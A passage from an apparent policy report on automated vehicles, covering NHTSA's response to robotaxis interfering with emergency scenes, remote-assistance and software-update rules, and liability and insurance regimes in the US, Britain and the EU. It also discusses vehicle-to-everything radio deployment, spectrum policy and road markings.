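The committee also foresaw that emergency crews would have too many guides to learn, because each developer writes its own. One directory for electric and other alternative-fuel vehicles already held 76 such guides. A common format would be an easy early step.

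Nineteen months later, NHTSA described many of the same failures. In a letter to developers on 8 July 2026, it identified a "clear pattern" of interference, including vehicles that drove straight into active emergency scenes. Jonathan Morrison, the agency's head, called this a "functional insufficiency", according to Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026). Safety engineers use that term for a system that works as designed but cannot cope with the situation, so a company cannot excuse the failure by saying that nothing was broken.

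Human drivers block fire engines too, but crews can usually wave or shout them out of the way. Morrison told an interviewer that month that emergency crews are "not bringing extra people to drive the vehicle off", Claims Journal reported.

The letter made a demand but set no deadline for results and no penalty. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department to AV Developers* describes it as a "call to action", and the agency promised to schedule meetings with developers by the end of the month. Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (2026) noted that the administration was simultaneously loosening federal rules for these vehicles.

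The next federal steps were mostly plans for more guidance. By the end of July, NHTSA had opened a public docket on rewriting its 2017 guidance, according to Holland & Knight. The subjects include emergency crews, remote assistance and procedures after a crash. The September strategy added a separate framework for emergencies that involve automated trucks. The guidance will be voluntary, but California's permit rules already set deadlines for answering emergency calls and clearing closed areas, so fire chiefs there have more to rely on than those in states that wait for federal guidance.

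### Remote staff and software updates

The January school-bus incident shows why the planned guidance needs to cover remote staff. In remote assistance, a person gives the vehicle information or advice while the ADS keeps driving, whereas in remote driving the person steers and brakes from a distance. Connection delay matters much more in remote driving, because a car at 30 miles an hour travels nearly seven metres in half a second. The Waymo in Austin was standing still, and a faster connection would not have improved the answer it received from remote staff.

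Senator Edward Markey (2026) asked NHTSA in March to investigate these operations after his own inquiry found that companies differ in where their remote staff work, what qualifications they need and how much delay is tolerated. Minimum training standards would help, but people will still make mistakes, so the guidance should also address what remote staff can authorise. For example, an assistant could be allowed to tell a car to keep waiting, but not to pass a bus while the car's cameras still register a possible stop signal. This restriction would leave some cars stuck behind parked buses.

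Software updates pose a different difficulty because they can introduce faults as easily as remove them. The school-bus fault came from a routine release. Waymo says it released the software on 20 August and deployed it broadly in mid-September, so the limited use in between apparently did not reveal the problem. Releasing software in stages helps only if the company is looking for the right events. The guidance could list events to check for in every release, including encounters with school buses.

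American law does not require a company to show NHTSA an update before installing it. Under UN rules that the European Union applies, a manufacturer must determine whether an update affects anything the authority approved and, if so, get approval first. Such a check might have stopped the August release, but it could also have delayed the November correction, and each week of delay would have meant another two million miles driven with the fault. A sensible rule would let companies install urgent safety corrections immediately, provided they report them the same day, and keep advance review for updates that change how the vehicle drives.

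## Liability and insurance

Someone hit by an automated vehicle may need money for hospital bills and lost wages, and the state may want to punish whoever was responsible. Compensation falls under civil law, where a claimant usually has to show only that their account is more likely true than not, while punishment falls under criminal law and requires the prosecutor to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt.

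Civil and criminal liability for a crash involving an automated vehicle can fall on different parties. After an Uber test vehicle killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe in 2018, the company settled with members of her family within two weeks. A county prosecutor later found no basis for charging Uber with a crime. The test driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation, although federal investigators had blamed both the driver and Uber.

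### Grounds for compensation

RAND's guide for policymakers explains the main American liability rules. Under negligence, people must pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. For example, a driver who doesn't bother to repair bad brakes and then injures a pedestrian is liable. Insurers settle most of these claims without a trial, using rules of thumb such as presuming that a driver who runs into the car ahead is at fault.

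Product liability covers harm from defective products. A car has a manufacturing defect if it differs from the maker's own design, perhaps because a worker cut a camera cable. It has a design defect if the design itself is unsafe, as it might be if the software loses track of cyclists at dusk. A missing or unclear warning can also be a defect. To judge a design, some courts ask whether the product was more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. Many others weigh the design's risks against its benefits, and may require the claimant to show that a reasonable alternative design existed.

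Strict liability means having to pay for harm even after taking all reasonable care. Most American states apply it to manufacturers, but in design-defect cases courts weigh the design's risks against its benefits, which brings back the question of whether the company acted reasonably.

No-fault insurance pays people injured in a crash regardless of who caused it. In return, they cannot sue other drivers unless their injuries are serious enough. RAND counted twelve states with such a system.

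### RAND's argument about manufacturers

RAND expected few liability problems for the owners of automated vehicles, because fewer crashes should mean cheaper insurance. It was more worried about manufacturers, for these reasons:

1. When software does the driving, people will blame the manufacturer and not the person in the driver's seat.
2. Manufacturers will therefore pay for more crashes than they do now, even if fewer crashes happen.
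3. Much of the benefit goes to people who did not buy the car, such as a cyclist it avoids, so the manufacturer cannot charge for it.
4. A company that compares its own costs with its own revenue will launch later, or charge more, than would be best for the public.

Liability does not have to delay a technology that saves lives, though each step of the argument that it could is plausible. As an invented example, suppose 10,000 conventional cars cause $10 million of injuries a year, of which drivers' insurers pay $9.8 million and manufacturers $200,000. Automated cars cut the total to $2 million, but manufacturers now pay $1.8 million of it.

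Manufacturers' annual costs have risen by $160 a car, while drivers' annual insurance costs have fallen by $960. A manufacturer could pass on the $160 in the price of the car and still leave the buyer $800 a year better off. RAND recognised that companies could insure themselves and pass on the cost, and concluded that the case for intervention was unclear.

Unpredictable costs are a better reason to worry. An insurer can price 200 scattered crashes a year more easily than one faulty software update that makes 20,000 cars misjudge the same kind of junction in the same week. RAND foresaw that a programming error might affect many cars at once and make insurance harder to price.

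Since then, Waymo has expanded to several cities without special protection from lawsuits. Ordinary liability has evidently not stopped a well-funded operator whose cars rarely injure anyone. A start-up without a wealthy parent company like Alphabet may find the risk harder to bear.

#### Remedies and their costs

Congress could limit lawsuits over automated vehicle crashes, as it did for nuclear power in 1957 and for the makers of small aircraft in 1994. When it protected vaccine makers in 1986, it also created a no-fault scheme to compensate injured people. Without such a scheme, a liability limit moves the cost of a crash from the company to the injured person.

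A limit on liability would also save the most money for the companies that injure the most people, while careful competitors would gain very little. RAND objected that injury law compensates victims, gives companies a reason to be careful and offers people a public way to prove that someone wronged them. Legislators would struggle to define which technologies deserved protection. If the aim is to reward benefits to other road users, a subsidy for vehicles with good safety records would do so more directly.

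The government could also insure the insurers against very large losses, as Congress did for terrorism in 2002. Victims could still claim in full, and the scheme would address the risk of a single bad update. It would need a high threshold and a realistic price, or companies would have less reason to test their updates.

A wider no-fault system would spare victims a dispute over whether the driver, the carmaker or its suppliers were to blame. RAND thought this would become more attractive as human error mattered less, though existing schemes have cost more than their supporters hoped. A legislature could instead declare that a human is always in control, whatever the software is doing. That would preserve today's insurance arrangements, but it would hold people responsible for driving they could not influence. It would make no sense for a Zoox, which has no driving controls.

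RAND preferred to leave liability to the courts, which would compare an automated vehicle's costs and benefits with those of a human-driven car. Its own example of a safety system that prevents 70 per cent of crashes, but could have prevented 90 per cent with more work, shows why this is difficult. Of every 100 crashes that would have happened without the system, 30 still happen, and the better version would have prevented 20 of those.

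If courts compare the system only with a human driver, the company can defend itself in all 30 cases and has little reason to do the extra work. If they compare it only with the better version, the company may decide not to launch at all. A fair rule would make the company pay for a crash if it had passed over an affordable improvement available at the time, but not just because the crash happened. The reasonable alternative design test already comes close to this.

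#### When federal standards block injury claims

Federal vehicle standards can also bar injury claims under state law. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court rejected a claim that a 1987 car should have had an airbag. The federal standard had deliberately let manufacturers choose among several kinds of restraint, and allowing the claim would have removed that choice. In *Williamson v. Mazda* (2011), the Court allowed a claim over a missing shoulder belt, because preserving the manufacturer's choice of belt was not an important aim of the rule.

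The competence standards that NHTSA is planning could raise the same issue. Suppose an injured cyclist argues that a car should have had lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. If the standard only sets a minimum for how the car must drive, the claim should survive, because under federal law meeting a standard does not exempt a company from ordinary injury law. If NHTSA deliberately leaves the choice of sensors open to encourage different designs, the company could cite *Geier*. The agency could prevent years of litigation by stating in the rule whether it intends to displace such claims.

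Safety standards can also help victims. RAND notes that under widely used American legal principles, a product that breaks a relevant safety rule is defective, but compliance does not prove that a product is safe.

### Who answers for the driving in Britain

The English and Scottish Law Commissions started from research showing that people find it harder to monitor a task passively than to do it themselves. They concluded that the law should not blame people for missing a hazard after telling them they need not watch the road. Their 2022 scheme, which Parliament largely adopted, divides a human driver's responsibilities among three parties:

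- The authorised self-driving entity is the company that answers for how the vehicle drives. The government must publish its name on a register, according to SHMA's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 one year on*.
- A licensed operator oversees any vehicle that travels without a user-in-charge, such as a robotaxi. Its staff do not have to watch the road, but they must respond when the vehicle has a problem. One company can be both the authorised entity and the operator.
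- The user-in-charge must be licensed, sober and awake in case the vehicle asks for help.

Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the user-in-charge commits no offence if the automated driving system breaks the law through the way it drives, such as by speeding or running a red light. The government deals with the company through regulatory sanctions instead. Users can still commit offences by being drunk, failing to pay a toll or leaving the car parked illegally. They also lose their immunity if they tamper with the equipment to make the system work where the government has not authorised it.

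The immunity can continue briefly after a human takes over. In the Commissions' example, an ADS turns the wrong way into a one-way street and hands control to the user just before a collision. The user commits no offence if a careful and competent driver could not have done better. These provisions are not yet in force.

### The insurer pays first

In Great Britain, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 sets a separate rule for compensation. When an automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer must compensate the people injured. Victims do not have to prove that anyone was careless or that the vehicle was defective. The insurer can then recover the money from anyone else who was liable to the victim, such as the manufacturer.

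The person in the driving seat can also claim, unless the accident happened entirely because they carelessly let the car start driving itself when it was not appropriate. An insurer may refuse to pay policyholders for their own injuries if they failed to install an update they knew, or should have known, was critical to safety. The insurer must still pay an injured cyclist, but the policy can allow it to reclaim the money from the owner.

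RAND's *Hacked Autonomous Vehicles* warns that American owners may also be liable if they reject a security update and a hacker then takes control of the car. A British victim, however, would not have to wait to be paid while the owner and the manufacturer argued over who was liable.

The section that creates the insurer's duty, *Liability of insurers etc where accident caused by automated vehicle*, has been in force since April 2021. It applies only to vehicles on a government list, and authorisation under the 2024 Act will replace that list. Anyone hit by a trial vehicle that is neither listed nor authorised would have to rely on ordinary negligence law. The early passenger pilots may use such vehicles, so ministers should make equivalent insurance a condition of every permit.

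The Law Commissions called the 2018 Act "good enough for now" but identified another gap. The Motor Insurers' Bureau, an industry body, compensates victims of uninsured conventional cars, but it does not cover claims under the 2018 Act. The Law Commissions recommended that the government provide equivalent protection.

They also warned that British product liability law, which dates from 1987, is hard to apply to new technology. It is unclear, for example, whether software sent over the air counts as a product. If insurers cannot recover claim costs from manufacturers, motorists will pay for design faults through their premiums, and manufacturers will have less reason to prevent those faults.

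### The American model act and the EU directive

Like the British scheme, the Uniform Law Commission's 2019 model act makes a company responsible for the driving. But it does not require an insurer to pay first, so an injured person still has to claim under the state's ordinary injury law. The act could help indirectly, because it identifies a company responsible for obeying traffic laws, and in many states breaking those laws is evidence of negligence.

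The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) deals with compensation from manufacturers and leaves traffic offences to national law. It replaces a 1985 directive and expressly treats software as a product. It applies to products first sold or put into service after 8 December 2026, so a car first sold and put into service by then remains under the old rules even if it hits someone in 2030.

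A claimant must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but does not have to prove carelessness. Several provisions make this easier:

- Once a claim is plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If it does not comply, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- The court makes the same presumption if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.
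- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a claimant who shows that a defect probably existed can benefit from a presumption. The same applies to the causal link.

The company can try to rebut each presumption.

The directive also suits software that changes after sale. A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it sold the product, but not if the defect came from its own update or from its failure to supply an update needed for safety. This provision covers defects like Waymo's school-bus fault, which the company traced to a routine software release. Releasing a better version does not by itself prove that the old one was defective, so companies can improve their software without conceding every earlier claim.

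Manufacturers can still avoid liability if the state of scientific and technical knowledge made the defect impossible to discover, a defence that could matter a great deal for complex AI models. The test is demanding, because it is not enough that the company's own engineers missed the defect. The right to compensation also generally expires ten years after the product reaches the market, which disadvantages people hit by old cars.

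#### National implementation

EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and many were slow to prepare. By late summer only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, according to *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a survey by the law firm Reed Smith. Twelve others had drafts, with Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands furthest along. Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress. Baird (2026) also counted three finished countries in September.

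If a country misses the deadline, claimants there normally cannot use the directive itself against a private company, although judges must interpret existing law to fit it as far as they can. National laws will still differ after every country has implemented the directive. Finland, for example, will not allow the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect. Finland and Sweden have also proposed wording that may make it easier for claimants to use the presumptions for complex cases, but Reed Smith doubts whether the directive permits this.

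### An injured cyclist under three systems

Suppose a privately owned car has a Level 3 feature that works on city streets. The user is watching a film, as the feature allows, when the car fails to recognise a cyclist at dusk and hits her. Her losses total 100,000 in local currency, with 60,000 for medical bills and lost pay and 40,000 for pain and suffering. In the German version of this example, the car went on sale after the new directive took effect there, and in the British version it is authorised under the 2024 Act.

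| | California | Great Britain | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays first | Perhaps nobody, until she shows that someone is liable | The car's insurer | The car's insurer |
| What she must prove | The user was careless or the car was defective | The car caused the accident while driving itself | The car's operation caused her injury |
| Who holds the main evidence | The manufacturer | The manufacturer | The manufacturer |
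| Who may bear the cost in the end | The manufacturer, the user's insurer or the cyclist | The manufacturer, if the insurer can prove its case | The manufacturer, if the insurer can prove its case |

In California, the owner's insurer pays only if the owner or user is liable, and a user who followed the instructions may not have been careless. Even if the insurer accepts the claim, the minimum policy covers just $30,000 for one person's injuries.

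The cyclist could sue the manufacturer over the design and demand its logs once the case had begun. But if experts and other costs came to $80,000 and she had a 60 per cent chance of winning, she would recover $60,000 on average, $20,000 less than she spent. A valid claim can therefore go unpaid because it is too small to justify the cost of suing.

In New York, which has no-fault insurance, the car's insurer would pay up to $50,000 towards an injured person's medical bills and lost pay, regardless of who was at fault. The injured person would still have to prove liability to recover the rest of their losses.

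The law professor William Widen and the engineer Philip Koopman argue that courts should hold a "computer driver" to the same duty of care as a human driver and make the manufacturer responsible for its negligence. This would make cases like the cyclist's much cheaper, because she would need to show only that a careful driver would have seen her and would not have to examine the software's design.

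If an automated vehicle injures a cyclist in Britain while driving itself, and her losses come to £100,000, the vehicle's insurer owes her the full amount. If she had been riding without lights and a court held her 20 per cent responsible, the insurer would owe £80,000. The expensive dispute over the software takes place afterwards, between the insurer and another company. An insurer with 40 similar claims, worth £4 million in total, can justify spending £200,000 on experts.

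The Law Commissions recommended a legal duty on manufacturers to give insurers the data they need to decide claims. Without this duty, a manufacturer could favour its own insurance partner by refusing data to other insurers.

In Germany, the registered keeper of a vehicle is liable for injuries it causes in operation, even if nobody was careless. EU law lets the victim claim directly from the keeper's insurer. The insurer can then take over the victim's rights against the manufacturer, including the benefit of the EU Product Liability Directive's rules on disclosure and presumptions. This gives it a better chance of recovering the money than a British insurer has. Some EU countries are less generous to victims, such as Ireland, where an injured person normally has to prove negligence.

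#### If the user ignored a request to take over

Now suppose the car recognised roadworks ahead and gave the user ten seconds to take over, but the user kept watching the film. The car began to slow down in its lane and hit the cyclist two seconds after the time ran out.

In California, this makes the cyclist's first step easier, because the user was plainly careless. But it can leave part of her losses unpaid. In a state where each party pays only its own share, a jury might assign 70 per cent of the blame to the user, who would owe $70,000, and 30 per cent to the manufacturer, which would owe $30,000. If the user had a $30,000 policy and no savings, $40,000 would go unpaid. California would let her collect all $60,000 of her medical bills and lost pay from either party, but to collect from the manufacturer she would first have to prove that the car was defective.

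In Britain, the same insurer should pay in full, but the legal basis might change. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 amends the 2018 rule so that a vehicle is "driving itself" while an authorised feature is on, and each authorisation will define when a feature counts as on. The Law Commissions proposed that a feature should count as off once the time for taking over had run out. Under that definition, the cyclist would have to prove that the user was negligent. She would probably succeed, but which rule applies should not depend on a two-second delay. Authorisations would protect victims better if a feature counted as on until a human took control or the car stopped.

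The user's immunity from driving offences ends after the ten seconds. Ignoring the request is not an offence in itself, but the user could be charged with an offence such as careless driving for what the car does next. The immunity continues if the offence happened because the vehicle did not meet its requirements for dealing with an unanswered request.

Defendants who rely on the immunity must normally prove that the time allowed for taking over had not run out. If they instead blame the vehicle's response, they need only produce enough evidence to raise the issue, and the prosecutor must then disprove it. In both cases, they depend on logs held by a company that may have an interest in blaming them. Any duty to share this data with insurers should therefore include sharing it with accused users.

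In Germany, the cyclist's claim on the insurer is unchanged. The manufacturer may also be liable, for example if the alert was too faint to notice. The directive does not let the manufacturer pay the cyclist less because someone else was also at fault. Courts must consider how people can reasonably be expected to use a product, and a manufacturer that invites people to watch films should expect some of them to respond late to an alert.

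### What the courts have decided

The best-known trials concern driver assistance, which requires the human driver to watch the road. Most cases involving an automated driving system (ADS) have ended in settlements, which create no precedent.

| Case | System | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Benavides v. Tesla*, 2025 | Driver assistance | A Florida jury put a third of the blame on Tesla |
| Two California trials, 2023 | Driver assistance | Both juries found for Tesla |
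| Prosecution of Kevin Aziz Riad, 2023 | Driver assistance | The driver received probation for two deaths |
| *Nilsson v. General Motors*, 2018 | ADS with a test driver | General Motors settled with a motorcyclist |
| Pedestrian dragged by a Cruise robotaxi, 2023 | ADS | Cruise settled, reportedly for $8 million to $12 million |
| *Hanki v. Waymo*, filed in 2025 | ADS | A cyclist sued over a car door |

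In *Benavides*, a Tesla driver using Autopilot dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through a junction at about 60 miles an hour, killed Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injured Dillon Angulo. The driver admitted he had not been paying attention, but the jury held Tesla 33 per cent responsible and ordered it to pay about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal.

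The verdict does not show how a jury would treat an ADS, because Tesla's main defence was that the driver had to supervise the car. A manufacturer whose system lets people stop watching would find that defence much harder to use.

The evidence in *Benavides* is more directly relevant to automated vehicles. Tesla said it could not find important data from the crash, but a specialist working for the victims recovered it from the car's computer. Most people with a $100,000 claim could not afford such a specialist, so the EU presumption against companies that fail to disclose evidence would be worth copying in the United States.

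Jenifer Hanki's lawsuit against Waymo involves a hazard that has little to do with steering or braking. She alleges that a passenger opened the door of a stopped Waymo into her path in San Francisco, and that she was thrown into a second Waymo. A human taxi driver might have warned the passenger or stopped somewhere else. The British rule might not help in such a case, because it covers a vehicle that is "travelling" with its automated feature on, and a court could decide that a car letting out passengers is not travelling. British ministers could clarify, before robotaxis become common, that the insurer's duty lasts until the passengers have left and the doors are shut.

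## Connected-vehicle infrastructure

Many crashes happen because one road user cannot see another in time. In 1999 the US government set aside radio spectrum so that vehicles could exchange warnings, and transport officials have been trying to get the radios into cars and onto roadsides ever since. Driverless services started without these radios, and policymakers now get conflicting advice about how much to adapt roads to automated vehicles.

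### Automation and connection

A vehicle can be automated, connected, both or neither. Automation means that software does the driving, and connection means that the vehicle exchanges information with other vehicles or with the road, which engineers call vehicle-to-everything (V2X) communication.

| | Without V2X | With V2X |
|---|---|---|
| A human drives | Most cars on the road | A snowplough that can override red traffic lights |
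| An ADS drives | A robotaxi that relies on its own sensors and maps | A driverless truck that also receives warnings from roadside equipment |

Colorado and Utah already have snowploughs of this kind, according to the National Academies' *The Power and Promise of Advanced Automation and Autonomy* (2026), a chapter of the volume *Transforming Transportation*. The robotaxi in the table is connected to its control room over the mobile network, but it does not exchange messages with the cars around it.

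The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Saving Lives with Connectivity* (2024), a national plan for vehicle-to-everything (V2X) communication, describes two ways of sending messages. In direct V2X, a vehicle broadcasts its position, speed and other data to any receiver in range, typically ten times a second over a few hundred metres. Traffic lights can also broadcast their current colour and the time until they change. Network V2X uses ordinary mobile networks. It is slower but reaches further, so it is better suited to reporting roadworks five miles ahead than to warning of a car about to run a red light.

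### A car hidden at a junction

Suppose an automated car approaches a green light at 30 miles an hour while a human driver on the crossing street is about to run the red light at the same speed. A building on the corner blocks the view until both cars are 15 metres from the point where their paths cross. The automated car needs 19.5 metres to stop on a dry road, as in the parked-van example, so it hits the other car at about 18 miles an hour.

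If both cars have V2X radios, the automated car can receive the other car's position and speed while the building still hides it. At 40 metres from the crossing point, the automated car is three seconds from a collision and needs about 20 metres to stop. Buildings weaken the signal, but it will usually carry far enough.

Approaching at 20 miles an hour would also have prevented the crash, but few drivers slow down that much at a green light.

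Vehicle-to-everything (V2X) communication cannot replace the car's own sensors, because it can miss road users that have no radio. Another car may not have one, and a child on a bicycle almost certainly does not. Satellite positioning can also be several metres out among tall buildings, enough to put a car in the wrong lane.

### Why few people would buy a radio

A direct warning between two vehicles works only if both have compatible radios. If 20 per cent of vehicles have them and vehicles meet at random, the chance that two vehicles that meet will both have one is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4 per cent. With two incompatible types of radio, each in 10 per cent of vehicles, the chance that both have the same type falls to 2 per cent.

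The first buyers therefore get very little for their money. In a hypothetical example, a radio costs $200 and would be worth $300 to its owner over the life of the car if every other vehicle had one. Its value is proportional to the share of other vehicles that have one. The last column adds roadside equipment worth $150 to each owner, regardless of how many other vehicles have radios.

| Share of vehicles with a radio | Encounters in which both have one | Value to a new buyer | Value with roadside equipment |
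|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | Almost none | $0 | $150 |
| 20% | 4% | $60 | $210 |
| 50% | 25% | $150 | $300 |
| Two-thirds | 44% | $200 | $350 |
| 90% | 81% | $270 | $420 |

Without help, a radio is not worth its price until two-thirds of vehicles have one, and they never will if everybody waits. Advisers have considered three ways out:

- **A mandate** makes every new car carry a radio, whatever it is worth to the first buyers. It still takes time. If new cars replace 6 per cent of the fleet each year, the share reaches 20 per cent in just over three years and two-thirds in about eleven.
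- **A subsidy** has to cover the gap between price and value. In this example, that means $200 for the first buyer and $140 when 20 per cent of vehicles have radios.
- **Roadside equipment** lowers the point at which people will buy unaided from two-thirds of vehicles to one-sixth. It can also help against road users who have no radio, because a camera at the junction can detect a cyclist and the roadside unit can broadcast a warning.

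Vehicles do not meet at random, so a small start is more worthwhile than the 4 per cent suggests. Trucks that serve the same port meet each other all day. A snowplough needs only a traffic light with a matching radio, so a city can benefit from equipping its own fleet before any private motorist buys the technology. A large carmaker can also create a small network by itself, as Volkswagen began to do in Europe when it made direct V2X standard on the Golf in 2019.

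### Spectrum and the abandoned mandate

In 1999 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which manages civilian radio spectrum in the United States, reserved 75 megahertz around 5.9 GHz for transport. Radios in this band were to use dedicated short-range communications, a relative of Wi-Fi. Carmakers hardly used the band, and in 2013 the FCC proposed letting ordinary Wi-Fi devices share part of it.

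RAND's guide for policymakers, first published the following year, discussed whether to keep the spectrum reserved. The case for doing so was that a collision warning is useless if other traffic on the channel delays it, and that no carmaker will invest in radios for a band it might lose. But if the spectrum sits idle, millions of people lose the chance to use it for something else.

In January 2017, NHTSA proposed to require vehicle-to-vehicle radios in all new light vehicles. It estimated that two applications, one for crossing traffic and one for left turns, could prevent 439,000 to 615,000 crashes and save 987 to 1,366 lives a year once practically every vehicle had a radio. The lives saved would equal about 3 per cent of American road deaths in 2024. If the benefit is proportional to the share of encounters in which both vehicles have radios, 20 per cent adoption would save only about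 40 to 55 lives a year.

NCHRP Report 845 came out the same year. Its strategies for state and local governments included subsidies for connected vehicles and public investment in roadside equipment, along with the measures on road pricing and shared rides. The foreword to the report by Zmud and colleagues called NHTSA's rulemaking "a key driver" of the technology. State investment made most sense alongside a federal mandate that would put connected vehicles on the road. Without those vehicles, states would have paid for roadside equipment whose messages hardly anyone could receive.

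*Automated Vehicles 3.0* (2018) affirmed that the U.S. Department of Transportation was still working to keep the band usable for safety. But the department does not control spectrum, and in November 2020 the FCC gave the lower 45 megahertz to Wi-Fi and other unlicensed uses. It left 30 megahertz for transport and chose a different standard, cellular V2X, which uses mobile phone technology but can also send messages directly between vehicles. Radios built to the old standard cannot communicate with cellular V2X radios.

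NHTSA formally withdrew its proposed vehicle-to-vehicle communication mandate in November 2023 because the proposal specified dedicated short-range communications (DSRC), which would no longer be legal in the 5.9 GHz band. Anyone who wanted to install radios using the newer standard, cellular vehicle-to-everything (C-V2X), before the FCC finished its rules needed a waiver, and the FCC had granted 50 by April 2024. It adopted final rules that November and gave DSRC users about two years to stop, a period that is now almost over.

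The FCC had a reasonable case for taking back spectrum that carmakers had neglected for two decades. But the change was hardest on the cities and states that had bought equipment early on federal advice, because they had to replace it. Agencies should be wary of buying roadside radios whose value depends on what carmakers or another regulator do later. Equipment that helps a city's own buses or snowploughs from the first day is a safer purchase.

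### The 2024 national plan

The transport department published its V2X plan in August 2024, after more than 700 comments on a draft. State transport officials told the department that a plan with concrete goals was "what the transportation industry needed", according to AASHTO Journal's *AASHTO Comments on USDOT V2X Deployment Plan*. The executive summary of the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Saving Lives with Connectivity* lists targets for three periods, including these:

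| | By 2028 | By 2031 | By 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Highway System with V2X | 20% | 50% | All of it |
| Junctions with traffic lights that have V2X, in the 75 largest metropolitan areas | 25% | 50% | 85% |
| Vehicles | Two carmakers commit to radios that use the band | Five models can use the band | 20 models have V2X |

The plan sets much more demanding targets for road owners than for carmakers. If the 20 models with radios made up 10 per cent of traffic in 2036, only 1 per cent of encounters between vehicles would involve two of them. But 85 per cent of the big cities' traffic lights would have a radio, so about 8.5 per cent of all vehicles passing through junctions with lights in those cities could receive a warning. Under these targets, nearly all the benefit would come from roadside equipment.

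The U.S. Department of Transportation did not provide enough money to meet its 2028 target, which covers 44,000 of the National Highway System's roughly 220,000 miles. Installing one roadside unit per mile, at an assumed $20,000 each, would cost $880 million before maintenance. The department's plan counted about $200 million in active grant-funded projects. RCR Wireless News' *DoT releases national V2X plan* also reports $60 million in grants for work in Utah, Arizona and Texas, which may overlap with the $200 million.

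The evidence from pilots is also thin. In Tampa, the local expressway authority estimated that V2X and a collision warning had prevented 21 potential crashes with pedestrians. This is encouraging, but prevented crashes are hard to count.

It is unclear whether the department still intends to pursue the targets. The plan was never binding, and the department wrote that its goals implied neither a mandate nor dedicated federal funding. The September 2026 strategy superseded a series of statements about automated vehicles, but not the V2X plan, and there is no sign that the department has formally withdrawn or renewed the plan. The FCC met one of the 2028 targets early when it finished its rules, but a state would be unwise to budget assuming that federal money will follow for the rest.

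The newest federal money is for sharing data. In November 2026, the U.S. Department of Transportation directed $20 million to multistate highway projects through its Great American Digital Corridors program. The money can cover the full cost of a project, and priorities include roadwork safety and emergency response, according to FleetOwner's *DOT directs $20 million to launch Great American Digital Corridors program* (2026). Spread over the whole Interstate system, $20 million is about $400 a mile, which might connect some existing databases but would not pay for roadside radios.

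### What vehicles need and what would help them

The department now holds that automated vehicles must drive safely on roads as they are. Fischer and Lockridge both report that V2X and smart roads are not conditions for deployment, and that the department does not expect road owners to make capital investments specifically for automated vehicles in the foreseeable future. The National Academies chapter calls for the public and private sectors to keep working together so that infrastructure "will in fact meet" the demands of automation. The *IOO Strategic Roadmap for Accelerated Adoption of AVs*, written for state transport departments and other infrastructure owner-operators (IOOs), goes further and says that long-term success depends on their investments.

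The department is right about what a vehicle needs to be safe. A driverless truck that needed a roadside radio to cross a junction safely would be dangerous whenever the radio failed. In the San Francisco power cut of December 2025, such a radio would probably have lost power along with the traffic lights. Every automated vehicle must therefore be able to cope without roadside equipment, at least by stopping somewhere safe, and a regulator should not accept a safety case that assumes otherwise. The National Academies chapter does not dispute this.

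A vehicle that stops safely whenever it cannot interpret the road is of little use to its passengers and gets in the way of other road users. The condition of the road affects where a company can offer a service and how often its cars get stuck. A developer may exclude roads with faded lines from the operational design domain, in which case the places with the worst roads will get the service last. The department's $25 million research programme on automated vehicles in rural areas, awarded in March 2026, may show how serious this problem is.

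Automated vehicles that use high-definition maps depend much less on the quality of the road than those without them, according to the National Academies. The maps do not help human drivers in nearby lanes, who may swerve when the markings are unclear, and automated vehicles must respond to that as well.

Much of the remaining disagreement comes from the words "capital" and "specifically". Repainting lines is maintenance, and it helps everyone. Publishing road closures mostly takes staff time. A state could do both without departing from the federal strategy, and this would cover much of what the National Academies chapter recommends. The chapter also predicts that private companies will make most of the progress and that public agencies will mainly adapt to it.

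The two positions lead to different decisions about a project like Michigan's. In 2024 the company Cavnue finished building a three-mile pilot on Interstate 94, with roadside technology that collects data on traffic, weather, potholes and obstacles, according to Axios' *First look* (2024). CDLLife's *Project to build connected and automated express lane on I-94* reports that, after federal environmental approval in 2025, the state and Cavnue planned to extend it to 39 miles between Ann Arbor and Detroit. An official who expects automated vehicles to need such a lane might build it early, while one who accepts the federal view would ask whether faster crash detection and better road maintenance justify its cost even if no automated vehicle ever uses it. The second approach is better because the state can start to answer that question with data from the first three miles.

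### Cheaper measures

#### Markings and signs

The Eno Center for Transportation (2019), a policy research group, advised that well-kept pavements, road markings and signs could help automated vehicles and improve safety. The Federal Highway Administration's *Impacts of Automated Vehicles on Highway Infrastructure* (2021) asked the industry and road owners how roads might change at reasonable cost while still meeting the needs of human drivers.

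Vehicle-to-everything (V2X) radios help only vehicles that can receive their warnings, which is a good reason to start with road markings. Suppose a county can afford either radios at its busiest junctions or fresh lines on its rural roads, at the same annual cost. The radios would prevent 20 injury crashes a year if every vehicle had a receiver, and proportionately fewer if only some did. The lines would prevent two a year regardless, because every driver can see them. If 2 per cent of vehicles have receivers, the radios prevent 0.4 crashes a year, a fifth as many as the lines. The radios prevent more crashes than the lines once more than 10 per cent of vehicles have receivers.

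In December 2023 the Federal Highway Administration issued a new edition of the *Manual on Uniform Traffic Control Devices*, the national standard for signs, signals and markings. It is the first edition with a part on automated vehicles. This part recommends lines at least six inches wide on freeways, where four had been enough, and continuous markings where roadworks shift the lanes. It also covers electronic signs, which flicker too fast for people to notice but can look blank or broken to a camera. Most of this is advice that agencies can follow when they next repaint a road or replace a sign. According to Fischer, the Department of Transportation plans further revisions to support automated vehicles.

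#### Traffic rules as data

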